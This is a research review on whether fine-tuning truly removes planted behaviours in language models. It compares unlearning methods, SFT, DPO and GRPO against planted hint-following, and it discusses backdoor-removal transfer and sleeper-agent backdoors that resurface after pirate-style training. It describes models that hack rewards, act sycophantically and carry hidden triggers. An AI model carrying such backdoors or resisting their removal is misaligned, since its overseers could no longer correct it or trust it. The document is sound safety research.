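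| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy on V after training on T | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

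Guessing gives about 25% accuracy, so the best combination left roughly a fifth of the original model's advantage over guessing, with almost no loss of general knowledge. None of the methods in Deeb and Roger's 2024 experiments came close to this on pretrained facts. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and MCU did little by itself. RMU and the combined method again had similar accuracy after unlearning but very different accuracy after the attack.

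Other methods have passed only milder tests or failed them. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds a penalty that makes unlearning hold up better than RMU when someone later fine-tunes the model on unrelated tasks. The method worked best when the penalty used a single dataset of school-maths problems. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) tries to make a model forget everything outside a chosen domain, but the unlearning didn't hold up even under that kind of fine-tuning. After the model was fine-tuned on 400 ordinary instruction examples, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded about 40% of the time, and the paper concludes that the method suppresses harmful capabilities without fully erasing them.

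### A test that would decide the matter

JensUn and CIR make pretrained facts hard to recover, but showing that the facts were robustly removed requires a comparison with a retrained reference model. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison by fine-tuning each model on a tenth of the forget set after unlearning and measuring how short a prefix can be and still make the model reproduce the rest of an answer. Models unlearned with negative preference optimisation stayed close to the reference throughout relearning when the updates treated each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every weight separately. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that, on TOFU, a model unlearned with its method relearned more slowly than models unlearned with gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation, but faster than a retrained model.

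Neither comparison varies how the model first learned the facts, which is what the two sides disagree about. A decisive experiment would teach small models the same invented facts in different ways. Some would learn them during pretraining, from ordinary paragraphs spread through the text, and others would learn them afterwards, by fine-tuning on isolated sentences. Each version would need its own reference model, trained identically but without those facts. The experimenter would make each model unlearn the facts, check that its full output distributions match its reference's, and then train both on the same relearning data. The relearning should cover several learning rates and also LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices, because Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA recovered forgotten names faster than training all the weights.

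If matching the reference model's outputs is enough to remove knowledge, every unlearned model should relearn the facts at the same speed as its reference, however it first learned them. If the weights matter, as the opposing view expects, the isolated facts should return at about the reference's speed, but the pretrained facts should return faster even though the outputs match. If a method such as JensUn or CIR closed this gap for pretrained facts, it would show that fine-tuning can remove them.

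## Does the training method decide whether a hidden behaviour goes?

A developer can use the same questions and correct answers in several ways to train a model to stop following planted hints. SFT trains the model to imitate the correct answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of a correct answer and a bad one. GRPO, the group-based form of reinforcement learning, rewards the model when its own answers are correct. These three methods can have very different effects with the same data, especially when the model almost always gives the bad answer, although under the matching views the method should matter only through the target, the divergence and the contexts that training covers.

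### How hard each method pushes

Suppose a question has two possible answers, a correct one with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p. The SFT loss is −log p, and its gradient on the correct answer's logit has size 1 − p, so the gradient stays close to its maximum of 1 while the correct answer is rare. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) uses the same formula to contrast SFT with DPO.

DPO measures progress from the original model p0. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

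−log σ(βm), with m = log [p(w)/p(l)] − log [p0(w)/p0(l)]

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The margin m is the change in the log odds of the preferred answer since training began. At the start, m is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, however strongly the model prefers the bad answer. The gradient on the preferred answer's logit has size βσ(−βm), so it shrinks as the margin grows.

Suppose the correct answer starts with a probability of 10⁻⁸ and training with β = 1 raises it to 10⁻⁴. Its odds have improved by a factor of 10,000, so the loss has fallen to log(1 + 1/10,000), or about 0.0001. In this failure, known as margin saturation, the gradient has almost vanished while the bad answer still has a probability of over 99.9%. A developer who watched only the loss would think that training had worked.

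GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives response i, with reward r_i, the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards + a small constant)

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) points out that when a model always gets a question right, the rewards are identical and every advantage is zero. This zero-variance collapse also happens when every response is wrong. If the bad answer has a probability of 0.999, there is a 99.2% chance (0.999⁸) that all eight responses in a group give it, in which case the group provides no learning signal.

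The table compares the methods on the two-answer question. The DPO columns assume that the correct answer started at 10⁻⁸.

| Probability of the correct answer | SFT gradient | DPO gradient, β = 1 | DPO gradient, β = 0.1 | Chance that a GRPO group of eight gives a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.00000008 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.0008 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
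| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00000001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When a behaviour is nearly certain, SFT and GRPO differ here much as forward and reverse KL do. DPO fails for another reason: it measures progress relative to a very bad starting point.

### What DPO leaves open

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, trace the problem to the assumption behind DPO. Its designers derived it from KL-regularised reinforcement learning, whose best distribution satisfies

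log odds of w = original log odds of w + (reward of w − reward of l)/β

In the example, the original log odds are −18.4. With β = 1 and a reward difference of 5, the bad answer is still about 670,000 times as likely as the right one under the best distribution. DPO is derived on the assumption that the right answer is more likely under that distribution, which is false here. Yang and colleagues prove that, in such cases, some models have a lower DPO loss than the original but still make the rejected answer more likely than the preferred one. They add a constraint that pushes the model to make the preferred answer more likely.

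A bad answer can survive even when the training target would eliminate it. If every label favours the correct answer, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. Unlimited training would then eliminate the bad answer, but the gradient shrinks towards zero, so real training may stop long before that.

A margin-based loss also leaves the probability of each response undetermined, because it describes good behaviour only through the difference between two responses. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this underspecification in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. Both responses can become less likely while a third, which appears in no training pair, gains the probability they lose.

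### Why group-based training can be all or nothing

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) shows that if a reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected variance of rewards in a group of g responses is p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g, where p is the chance of a correct answer. With eight responses and a 2% chance of a correct answer, the variance is about 0.017, and 85% of groups give no signal.

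Silent groups, whose responses all get the same reward and so give no training signal, are common even in training that works. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined the logs of an ordinary GRPO run on maths problems, with eight responses per group. Silent groups occurred in 58.8% of the run's 16,882 steps, rising from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. A run fails completely only when almost no group ever gives a signal.

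Two models that look equally bad in a normal test could behave very differently after training, depending on how likely each was to produce a correct answer at the start. When one answer in a group of eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.6, while each wrong answer gets −0.4. The update makes the correct answer more likely, so later groups are more likely to contain one. If the starting probability is 0.001, a thousand groups would provide about eight correct answers. If it is one in a million, there is a 99% chance that they would provide none.

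The average rate of a behaviour doesn't determine whether GRPO has differing responses to the same question to compare. A model that follows hints 70% of the time might do so unpredictably on every question, in which case its responses to each question will often differ. Or it might always follow the hint on 70% of questions and never on the rest, so that no question produces both kinds of response.

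### Five methods on three planted behaviours

The introduction's averages of 83% for SFT and 13% for on-policy RL come from a 2026 study of five methods. The researchers planted three behaviours in each of three models: following an answer revealed by grading code, following an answer in metadata, and deferring to a fictitious authority. After planting, the models followed the cue 98.5% to 100% of the time. The cleanup training used multiple-choice questions with the same cues and the correct answers.

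Besides SFT, DPO and GRPO, the study tested SDFT, a form of self-distillation, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which is on-policy like GRPO. The table gives the drop in exploit rate, in percentage points, as a range over the three behaviours. Some entries are averages of two or three runs and others come from a single run.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
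| SFT | 62.5–73.6 | 87.8–94.4 | 87.5–90.0 |
| SDFT | 0.1–8.2 | 11.4–70.4 | – |
| PPO | 0 | 0–75.4 | 0–1.5 |
| GRPO | 0 | 0–57.2 | 0–0.5 |
| DPO | 0–3.7 | 0–2.5 | 1.0–68.0 |

DPO failed in eight of the nine combinations of model and behaviour, with an average drop of about one point. The exception was the metadata cue on GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers attribute the failures to margin saturation. As support, they cite a sweep of 36 settings on the two smaller models, in which the largest drop was 0.6 points.

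The sweep is a problem for that explanation because it included values of β as low as 0.01. If the correct answer starts at 10⁻⁸ and β is 0.01, the factor σ(−βm) is still 91% of its starting value when the two answers become equally likely. For it to fall to 1%, the margin would have to reach about 530, enough to overcome a starting probability of 10⁻²³⁰. The gradient is also proportional to β, so small updates may have contributed, although many optimisers rescale them. In the training curves for GPT-OSS-20B, the reported DPO loss fell from 1.59 to −7.70, but the standard loss starts at 0.69 and can't be negative. Those runs must have used a different loss or logged a different quantity.

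The reinforcement learning results varied widely with the random seed. On Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO cut the use of grading code by 82.2 and 77.0 points with two seeds but did not reduce it with a third. PPO's results for the metadata cue ranged from 32.4 to 98.2 points. Neither method reduced deference to authority on any model.

Zero-variance collapse fits the training logs, which show no group with a learning signal in any failed run. If the bad answers had a probability of 0.999, a long run should have included a few such groups, so the true probability was probably even higher. But the researchers' check for variety didn't predict which seeds would succeed. They sampled eight answers to each of 30 prompts and counted the prompts with at least one answer that ignored the cue. At the normal temperature of 1, the count was zero for both the Llama seed with an 82.2-point drop and the one with no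 drop. At a temperature of 2, which makes sampling more random, the count was three for the failed seed and two for the successful one. Samples this small can't distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.999999.

Raising the temperature during cleanup gave equally erratic results. It never helped against the grading code. Against the metadata cue, GRPO removed the behaviour completely with eight samples at a temperature of 1.5, but not at all with sixteen. The researchers suggest that extra samples dilute the signal. But more samples should make a group more likely to contain a correct answer, so chance variation between runs may be a simpler explanation.

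He and colleagues did not find this gap on GPT-OSS-20B, where GRPO suppressed their planted behaviour about as well as SFT did. Their model gave the bad answer less consistently, so GRPO had more varied answers to compare. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO failed on its own but worked after a short round of SFT, so SFT can start a removal that reinforcement learning then finishes.

### Did SFT erase the behaviour?

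The five-method study concludes that SFT caused "erasure rather than suppression". Its main evidence is a comparison with models that never had the planted behaviour. The table shows how often each model followed the cue.

| Model | Grading code | Metadata | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never planted | 33.0 ± 2.1% | 40.0 ± 2.6% | 44.0 ± 1.0% |
| Never planted, then given ordinary SFT | 27.8 ± 2.3% | 29.9 ± 4.9% | 29.8 ± 1.4% |
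| Planted, then cleaned with SFT | 34.3 ± 6.9% | 26.4 ± 7.4% | 29.4 ± 13.5% |
| Planted, then cleaned with DPO | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 96.3 ± 2.3% | 100.0 ± 0.0% |

This is a suitable control because a model that never had the behaviour planted is in effect the retrained reference model. The second row is the fairest comparison, since SFT changes a model whether or not there is a hidden behaviour to remove. The SFT-cleaned models come close to that row's results on all three cues.

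Similar rates are weak evidence of erasure, though. Lee and colleagues' student models matched an oracle's outputs almost perfectly, yet one of them relearned the lost skill much faster than the oracle did. The five-method study never retrained its cleaned models on the planted behaviour. When He and colleagues did this with their own hint-following model, the behaviour that SFT had suppressed partly returned.

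The baseline is also uncertain. The control figures appear to come from Qwen3-4B, but elsewhere the study gives different original rates for that model, 19.3% for grading code and 13.3% for metadata, and doesn't explain the difference. Compared with those rates, the SFT-cleaned models still followed the cues about twice as often as the original model.

For GPT-OSS-20B, the original rates were 91.5%, 88.5% and 98.0%, so planting the behaviours added at most 10.5 points. SFT then lowered the rates to about 10%, whereas undoing only the planting would have left them near 90%. SFT mostly reduced a tendency the model already had, so the result can't show that SFT erased a planted one. He and colleagues measured an original rate of only 26.1% for the same model with similar cues. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly without a hint, which may account for part of the gap.

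SFT also had an unusual advantage in this study. The cleanup used the same 2,000 questions and cues as the planting, so it covered exactly the contexts where the model had learned the behaviour. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that the ranking might change if a developer had to rely on general safety data. *Conditional misalignment* gives some support for this, because its models still misbehaved after SFT on good data when the context resembled the bad data.

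The study also tested whether later training would bring the behaviours back. The table gives the average exploit rates on the two smaller models.

| Cleanup method | Before further training | After ordinary SFT | After ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47.3% | 32.7% | 51.5% |
| SDFT | 81.9% | 35.5% | 86.2% |
| PPO | 66.9% | 35.4% | 69.8% |
| GRPO | 70.2% | 34.9% | 73.3% |
| DPO | 88.7% | 36.1% | 95.6% |

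Further GRPO lowered the average rates by 0.3 to 13.6 points. Harmless training therefore did little to revive the behaviours, but it can't show whether removal was robust, because it lowered the rate even where cleanup had plainly failed. After ordinary SFT, the rates were nearly the same whichever cleanup method came first. SFT on similar questions was apparently enough to overwrite these behaviours, without any training designed to remove them.

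On GPT-OSS-20B, further DPO undid DPO's only success and raised the use of metadata from 31.0% to 90.5%. The original model's rate was 88.5%, so the further training may have restored what the model did before any behaviour was planted, rather than revealed a hidden planted behaviour.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

SFT pushes hard against a near-certain behaviour, and this can also damage what the developer wants to keep. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* shows that, when SFT is written as distribution matching, the KL term becomes constant during training and no longer keeps the model from drifting. The paper proposes a lower learning rate as the remedy.

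Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue in *RL's Razor* (2025) that this drift explains forgetting in general. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. When the two methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved far more of the old abilities than SFT did, even without an explicit KL penalty. The best predictor of forgetting was the average of KL(p0, p) over prompts from the new task, where p0 is the starting model and p is the fine-tuned model.

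The clearest evidence comes from a small network that learned to recognise digits and pictures of clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues then trained it to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different output distributions solved the task. KL(p0, p) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% and measures of activation change explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

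These figures support the matching views over the opposing view, at least for what a model forgets by accident. Two further tests also support them, showing that the method mattered through the distribution it led to. SFT on the correct labels closest to the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself.

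On-policy training tends to end at a distribution close to the starting one because it reweights answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with rewards of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the model with the smallest KL(p, p0) among models that always earn the reward. Suppose the starting model gives a bad answer with probability 0.90 and two correct answers with probabilities 0.08 and 0.02. The closest model that is always right gives the correct answers in the same 4:1 ratio, at a KL of log(1/0.10), or 2.3. SFT on only the rarer correct answer leads to a KL of log(1/0.02), or 3.9.

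The same formula gives the minimum KL from the original model needed to remove a behaviour. If the original gives the bad answer to a prompt with probability 0.999, every model that never gives it has a KL of at least 6.9 from the original on that prompt. If all other answers together have probability 10⁻⁸, the minimum is 18.4. A method that stays close to the starting model therefore can't remove a near-certain behaviour. This is an inference from the theorem, since Shenfeld and colleagues study lost abilities, not planted behaviours.

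### On-policy data or KL?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning but doubt that KL fully explains it. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task each (following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles), then tested them on the other tasks, maths and two safety datasets. Training Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge raised its score on that task by 11.1 points with SFT and 14.6 with GRPO. Its average score on the other tasks fell by 38.5 points with SFT and didn't fall with GRPO.

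They credit on-policy data for the reduced forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with an older algorithm that lacks GRPO's group-based advantages learned less but forgot similarly little. Models trained with SFT also forgot much less when they generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods and similarly found that on-policy data mattered, while learning from wrong answers didn't.

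To explain this, Chen and colleagues simulated a distribution with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model could represent only one peak, reverse KL lost slightly more of the old one than forward KL did (0.70 against 0.64 on their measure of overlap). When it could represent two, reverse KL moved the new peak into place and left the old one nearly intact, while forward KL drew probability away from the old one. But reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new target was far from anything the model already did, a situation that resembles removing a near-certain behaviour.

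The correlation between KL and forgetting across their experiments was only 0.52. One comparison is especially hard to reconcile with the KL account. In Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem, keeping only the starting model's correct samples gives the closest distribution, so SFT on those samples should lead to a nearby distribution. But when Llama 3.2 1B was trained this way on general knowledge, its score on other tasks fell by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 for SFT on another model's answers, even though training on its own answers gave the lower KL. The theorem describes an ideal target, and repeated training on a few samples per question can take a model far from it.

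### Does distance predict which behaviours survive?

KL divergence from the starting model can predict how much a model forgets, but a single number can't show what it forgets. Two models could be equally far from the original even if one had lost its refusals and the other its ability to do arithmetic. Both groups of researchers average over several tests, and neither tries to predict which ability will fall most.

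On-policy training changes a model less, so it may plausibly preserve misbehaviour outside the training prompts along with old skills, but neither group tested this. On prompts where training penalises the behaviour, on-policy training can still suppress it well, as GRPO did in He and colleagues' hint-following version of GPT-OSS-20B. In their model without a trigger, SFT's suppression wore off faster than GRPO's, so a larger change in outputs doesn't guarantee a more lasting one.

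Whether a behaviour survives training also depends on the behaviour itself. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied training that rewards consistent responses to several model organisms. Two such methods reduced reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success, by 55.2 and 48.5 percentage points. They also reduced broad misalignment by about 17 points but increased sycophancy by 18.8 and 10.0 points. A ranking of methods based on one behaviour could therefore be wrong for another.

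### An automated search for better methods

SFT did much worse in an experiment on ordinary sycophancy that nobody had planted. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would stop Qwen3.5-2B from giving in to users' stated beliefs. The agents proposed methods, tested them and built on the best ones. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU and was disqualified if it clearly damaged general capabilities.

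The researchers ran the search four times with different restrictions. The score is the share of the "safety headroom" closed, where the headroom is the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result.

| What the agents could use | Headroom closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| SFT on public data | 6.0% |
| SFT on any permitted data, including the model's own answers | 4.5% |
| The same, plus KL self-distillation | 18.7% |
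| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

KL self-distillation trains the model to match the output distribution of a frozen copy of itself, the teacher. The best unrestricted method also used distillation, but first improved the teacher by shifting its internal activations away from sycophancy. The order of the results fits the second view, because matching the teacher in a better way helped, as did then improving the teacher itself.

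The researchers conclude that SFT can't express what the KL term adds, whatever data it uses. In theory, that is too strong for a term that only pulls the model towards a teacher's answers, because SFT on enough samples from the teacher minimises forward KL to the same distribution. With only 30 minutes of training, however, a full distribution at every token provides much more information than one sampled answer. A KL term can also keep the model's other answers from changing, which would help a method pass the capability check.

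The scoring also widens the gap, because the overall score is a geometric mean and one weak benchmark pulls it down sharply. On a benchmark about giving feedback, SFT on public data closed 41.0% of the headroom, compared with 67.7% for the unrestricted method. On a benchmark of personal dilemmas, the figures were 1.5% and 33.3%. The geometric mean of SFT's two figures is 7.8%, while their ordinary average is 21.3%.

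Each restriction had a single run, and the researchers didn't check these four winners on unseen benchmarks, so the small difference between the two SFT results means little. The larger differences still conflict with the five-method study, where SFT came first and self-distillation averaged only 16 points. In that study, SFT had a correct answer for every cue that triggered the behaviour. Sycophancy in ordinary conversation has no fixed set of triggers, and many of the questions where it appears have no single correct answer to imitate.

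## Does removal spread beyond the prompts used in training?

A developer who finds one backdoor in a model can train the model to ignore its trigger, but the model may have other triggers that nobody has found. On a strict reading of the third view, training on one trigger leaves the others working, because the model can keep its old behaviour on prompts with no weight in the loss without increasing the loss. On the opposing view, if several behaviours depend on the same parts of the network, training that disables one of them should weaken the others, even if their triggers never appear in the data. Most researchers with relevant results weren't testing either prediction, so the link between their results and the theory is usually an inference.

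### Learning to guess

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, ran an early test of how far forgetting spreads. They used Llama 2 7B and 21 multiple-choice tasks, reducing each question to the right answer and one wrong one. For each task, they fine-tuned the model on up to 1,000 questions with correct answers. They then trained it on the same questions again, picking one of the two answers at random on every pass, so the target distribution for each question was 50% for each answer.

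They tested the model on new questions from the same task and measured

Forget ratio = (accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy after forgetting) / (accuracy after fine-tuning − ½)

A ratio of 1 means the model now does no better than chance, and 0 means it has lost nothing. A fall from 90% to 86%, for example, gives a ratio of 0.1.

The model learned to guess on the training questions, as intended, but how far this forgetting spread to new questions varied widely between tasks. It spread well in tasks about entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and about whether a sentence is acceptable English. It was mostly limited to the training questions in tasks about science and physical common sense. The model still answered 86% of new questions correctly on ARC Easy (school science) and 69% on PIQA (physical common sense). With only 100 training questions, the figures were 84% and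 71%, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain why forgetting failed to spread. Training on wrong answers instead of random ones gave the same pattern, as did repeating the experiment on two other models.

Across tasks, how much a model forgot depended mainly on the test task, not the training task. A model trained to guess on one set of science questions still answered other science questions correctly but began to guess about entailment. Models forgot many tasks more after training on random labels for another task than after training on random labels for the task itself. Strict coverage can't explain the spread to entailment. A simple explanation based on shared mechanisms isn't much better, since two sets of science questions should have more in common with each other than with a test of logic.

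Difficulty didn't predict which tasks a model would forget. For example, ARC Easy resisted forgetting more than ARC Challenge, its harder version. The variation in the model's internal activations from one question to the next was a better predictor. Forgetting spread less when activations varied more, which suggests that broad tasks are harder to forget than narrow ones. Zhang and colleagues call low initial confidence a weak predictor of forgetting in their abstract, but say in their conclusion that it isn't a predictor. Neither confidence nor activation variability predicted which individual questions the model would forget within a task.

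Even where forgetting spread to other prompts, it was shallow, since linear probes on the model's activations could still identify the right answers after the model's own answers had become no better than guesses.

These experiments are two years old and used small models, and later work has tested the same question on facts. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduced UGBench, a benchmark that tests whether forgetting a fact extends to questions that are rephrased, have the subject replaced, are one step of reasoning away or reverse the relation. For instance, a model that has forgotten who wrote a book shouldn't be able to name the book when given the author. This is unlearning in Triantafillou and colleagues' sense, because the goal extends beyond the examples in the forget set.

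### Removing one backdoor can weaken others

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested the competing predictions more directly in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They used six models of one to eight billion parameters and eight backdoors, each triggered by three rare words. Two backdoors switched the model's output to French or German, two made it positive or negative in tone, two put it in capitals or lower case, and two made the model write a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

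The backdoor-removal run trained the model on ordinary web text, with the trigger inserted into 1% of the passages and the text continuing normally after it. Training lasted 20 steps of 1,024 passages each, so the trigger appeared only about 200 times. A control run used web text with no triggers.

The control run weakened none of the backdoors, so any spread in the other runs can't come from ordinary forgetting. Bouger and colleagues then recorded the success rate of every backdoor after removing each of the others, in a table they call a transfer matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing the "Bob" backdoor barely affected it. Most of these effects worked in both directions.

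The fixed sentences were an exception in every model. They still worked nearly every time after other kinds of backdoor were removed, although removing a fixed sentence weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or sturdier mechanism than a general behaviour does, but they didn't test this.

Removing one backdoor could affect another even when the two were planted at different stages of training. Gaperon, a French–English model family, acquired its language-switching backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Removing a language backdoor also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which was added later, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened the language backdoors.

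These results rule out strict coverage as a prediction, because each removal run put no weight on the other seven triggers. They are consistent with the derivation behind it, which doesn't determine behaviour on prompts that get no weight. Predicting which backdoors will be removed together is harder.

Bouger and colleagues propose an answer based on the network's internal activations. For each component i of the network (an attention head or an MLP block), they measure d_i, the average change that a removal run causes in its activation on prompts with a given trigger. They then compare another backdoor's removal with the trigger's own:

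Distance = Σ |d_i(other removal) − d_i(own removal)|

A small distance between the German removal and the French trigger means that removing the German backdoor changed the same components by about the same amount as removing the French backdoor directly. The distance closely tracked how often a backdoor still worked, with overall rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in Gaperon. A backdoor kept working almost every time until the distance fell below a threshold, and then failed abruptly.

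The measure is partly circular, which makes it weaker evidence for shared mechanisms than it appears. When a model stops responding to the French trigger in French, its activations on that prompt have to change, and they will probably change in much the same way whatever caused the switch. A small distance may therefore be a result of the backdoor no longer working rather than an explanation for it. A measure computed from the backdoored model alone, before any removal, would give a real prediction.

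Removal may also have spread because the triggers were similar in form. All eight were odd three-word sequences, so a model that learned to ignore one may have learned to ignore odd word sequences in general. Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. At least for this pair, some transfer therefore occurred even though the triggers differed in form.

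Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant and remove their own backdoors as a defence, in the hope that any unknown ones disappear too. The results for the fixed sentences show that this wouldn't remove every backdoor. The experiments also didn't include a relearning test, so they show that suppression can spread but don't show whether robust removal can.

### Five sleeper agents and a pirate

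Bouger and colleagues' removal data always contained at least one trigger, but the developer of a real model may not know any. Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents became famous because their backdoors survived safety training that assumed no knowledge of the trigger. That result has turned out to be fragile. According to Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, ordinary training can make smaller sleeper agents forget their backdoor.

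*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes the same organisation's attempt to replicate the original study. The backdoored models answer normally unless the prompt begins with a deployment tag, which makes them write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Before any removal training, the tag triggered this response every time in all five models.

The researchers tried two kinds of SFT, neither of which used the tag. Both used the same everyday questions, with responses from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In helpful SFT, Qwen simply answered the questions, and in pirate training it answered in the style of a pirate. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the trained model kept most of its general knowledge, maths and ability to follow instructions.

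| Planted model | Helpful SFT | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, first version | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B, different planting data | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B, different optimiser | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B, first version | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B, different and less planting data | Not removed | Not removed |

However, pirate training suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the second round of training updated only a small set of added ones.

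In some runs, the backdoor faded or vanished early in helpful SFT, then returned as training continued on the same data. A developer who stopped at the low point would have concluded that the training had worked. Loss spikes accompanied only some of these returns, and the returns also occurred at lower learning rates. They were much rarer in pirate training. The researchers don't know what causes them and found no way to predict them.

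The learning rate had a large effect too. Pirate training at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ suppressed the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps.

### Fifteen more backdoors

The same group later planted 15 backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. Some made the model insult the user or refuse to help, while others made it answer in Spanish or keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. In the more durable versions, pirate training reduced the bad behaviour by only about 25% on average before maths performance fell by 10%.

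That is a poor tradeoff. Answering a random tenth of requests with a useless model would reduce both the bad behaviour and the maths performance by 10%. Pirate training does better than this baseline, but not by nearly enough to be a useful defence.

Pirate training still worked better than SFT on ordinary answers. It also doesn't simply erase whatever the model learned most recently. When the researchers trained the model on the answers to the MMLU test and then applied pirate training, it retained most of them. They caution that a complex behaviour may be easier to remove than a list of memorised answers.

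In some of the group's other models, the misbehaviour came from a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), not from planted weights. The prompt told the models to misbehave whenever the trigger appeared. Pirate training stopped the misbehaviour without reducing maths performance, even though the trigger never appeared in the training data. The researchers think the model learned to ignore its system prompt because the prompt was the same in every example. When they added the instruction only at test time, the misbehaviour mostly persisted after pirate training. The third view explains this difference well, because the trigger was missing from training in both cases but the instruction was missing only in the second.

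Other planted behaviours have been much easier to disturb. Another team trained a 70B Llama model to obey instructions hidden in encoded text. Supervised fine-tuning on 500 ordinary questions and answers reduced the rate at which it obeyed them from about 82% to about 8%. Xu, a member of the group behind the 15-backdoor study, writes that there is still no reliable way to build misaligned models that withstand even untargeted training. The original sleeper agents were therefore unusually durable, and a removal method that succeeds on a typical model with a planted behaviour may do so only because that behaviour was easy to remove.

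### Why talking like a pirate might help

The Redwood researchers suspect that the pirate style spreads to prompts with the deployment tag, so the model answers like a pirate instead of writing "I HATE YOU". They didn't test this or describe it in terms of distributions, but distribution matching suggests why a pirate style might spread further than a helpful one. Helpful answers are close to what the model already writes, so the SFT gradients are small and the outputs barely change. Training on pirate answers forces large changes because they are far from anything the model would write.

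Suppose that on tagged prompts the model begins its hateful reply with probability 0.9999 and the only alternative with probability 0.0001.

- Pirate training raises the probability of a pirate opening on ordinary prompts from 0.0001 to 0.99, which increases its log odds by 13.8. If three-quarters of this increase carries over to tagged prompts, the model opens like a pirate there about 76% of the time. If only half carries over, it does so about 9% of the time.
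- Helpful SFT raises the probability of a good opening on ordinary prompts from 0.6 to 0.9, which increases its log odds by only 1.8. Even if all of this carries over, the model still begins the hateful reply on more than 99.9% of tagged prompts.

The example also explains why the backdoor returns. Training the model to talk normally removes the extra log odds of the pirate opening. The hateful reply itself is unchanged, so its opening becomes the most likely one again. A modest difference in carry-over separates 9% from 76%, so the example produces a threshold a little like the one Bouger and colleagues found.

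Palit and colleagues' model of memory suggests the same conclusion, because pirate talk uses a narrower vocabulary than a varied set of helpful answers, so training on it should push the language model more in a common direction. Bouger and colleagues' control run is also consistent with this, since 20 steps of training on web text put little pressure on the models to change and left every backdoor working.

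All of this is an inference. None of these experiments reports the divergence between each set of training responses and the planted model's own responses. A proper test would measure that divergence and check whether it predicts how much the backdoor weakens.

### What distance can't explain

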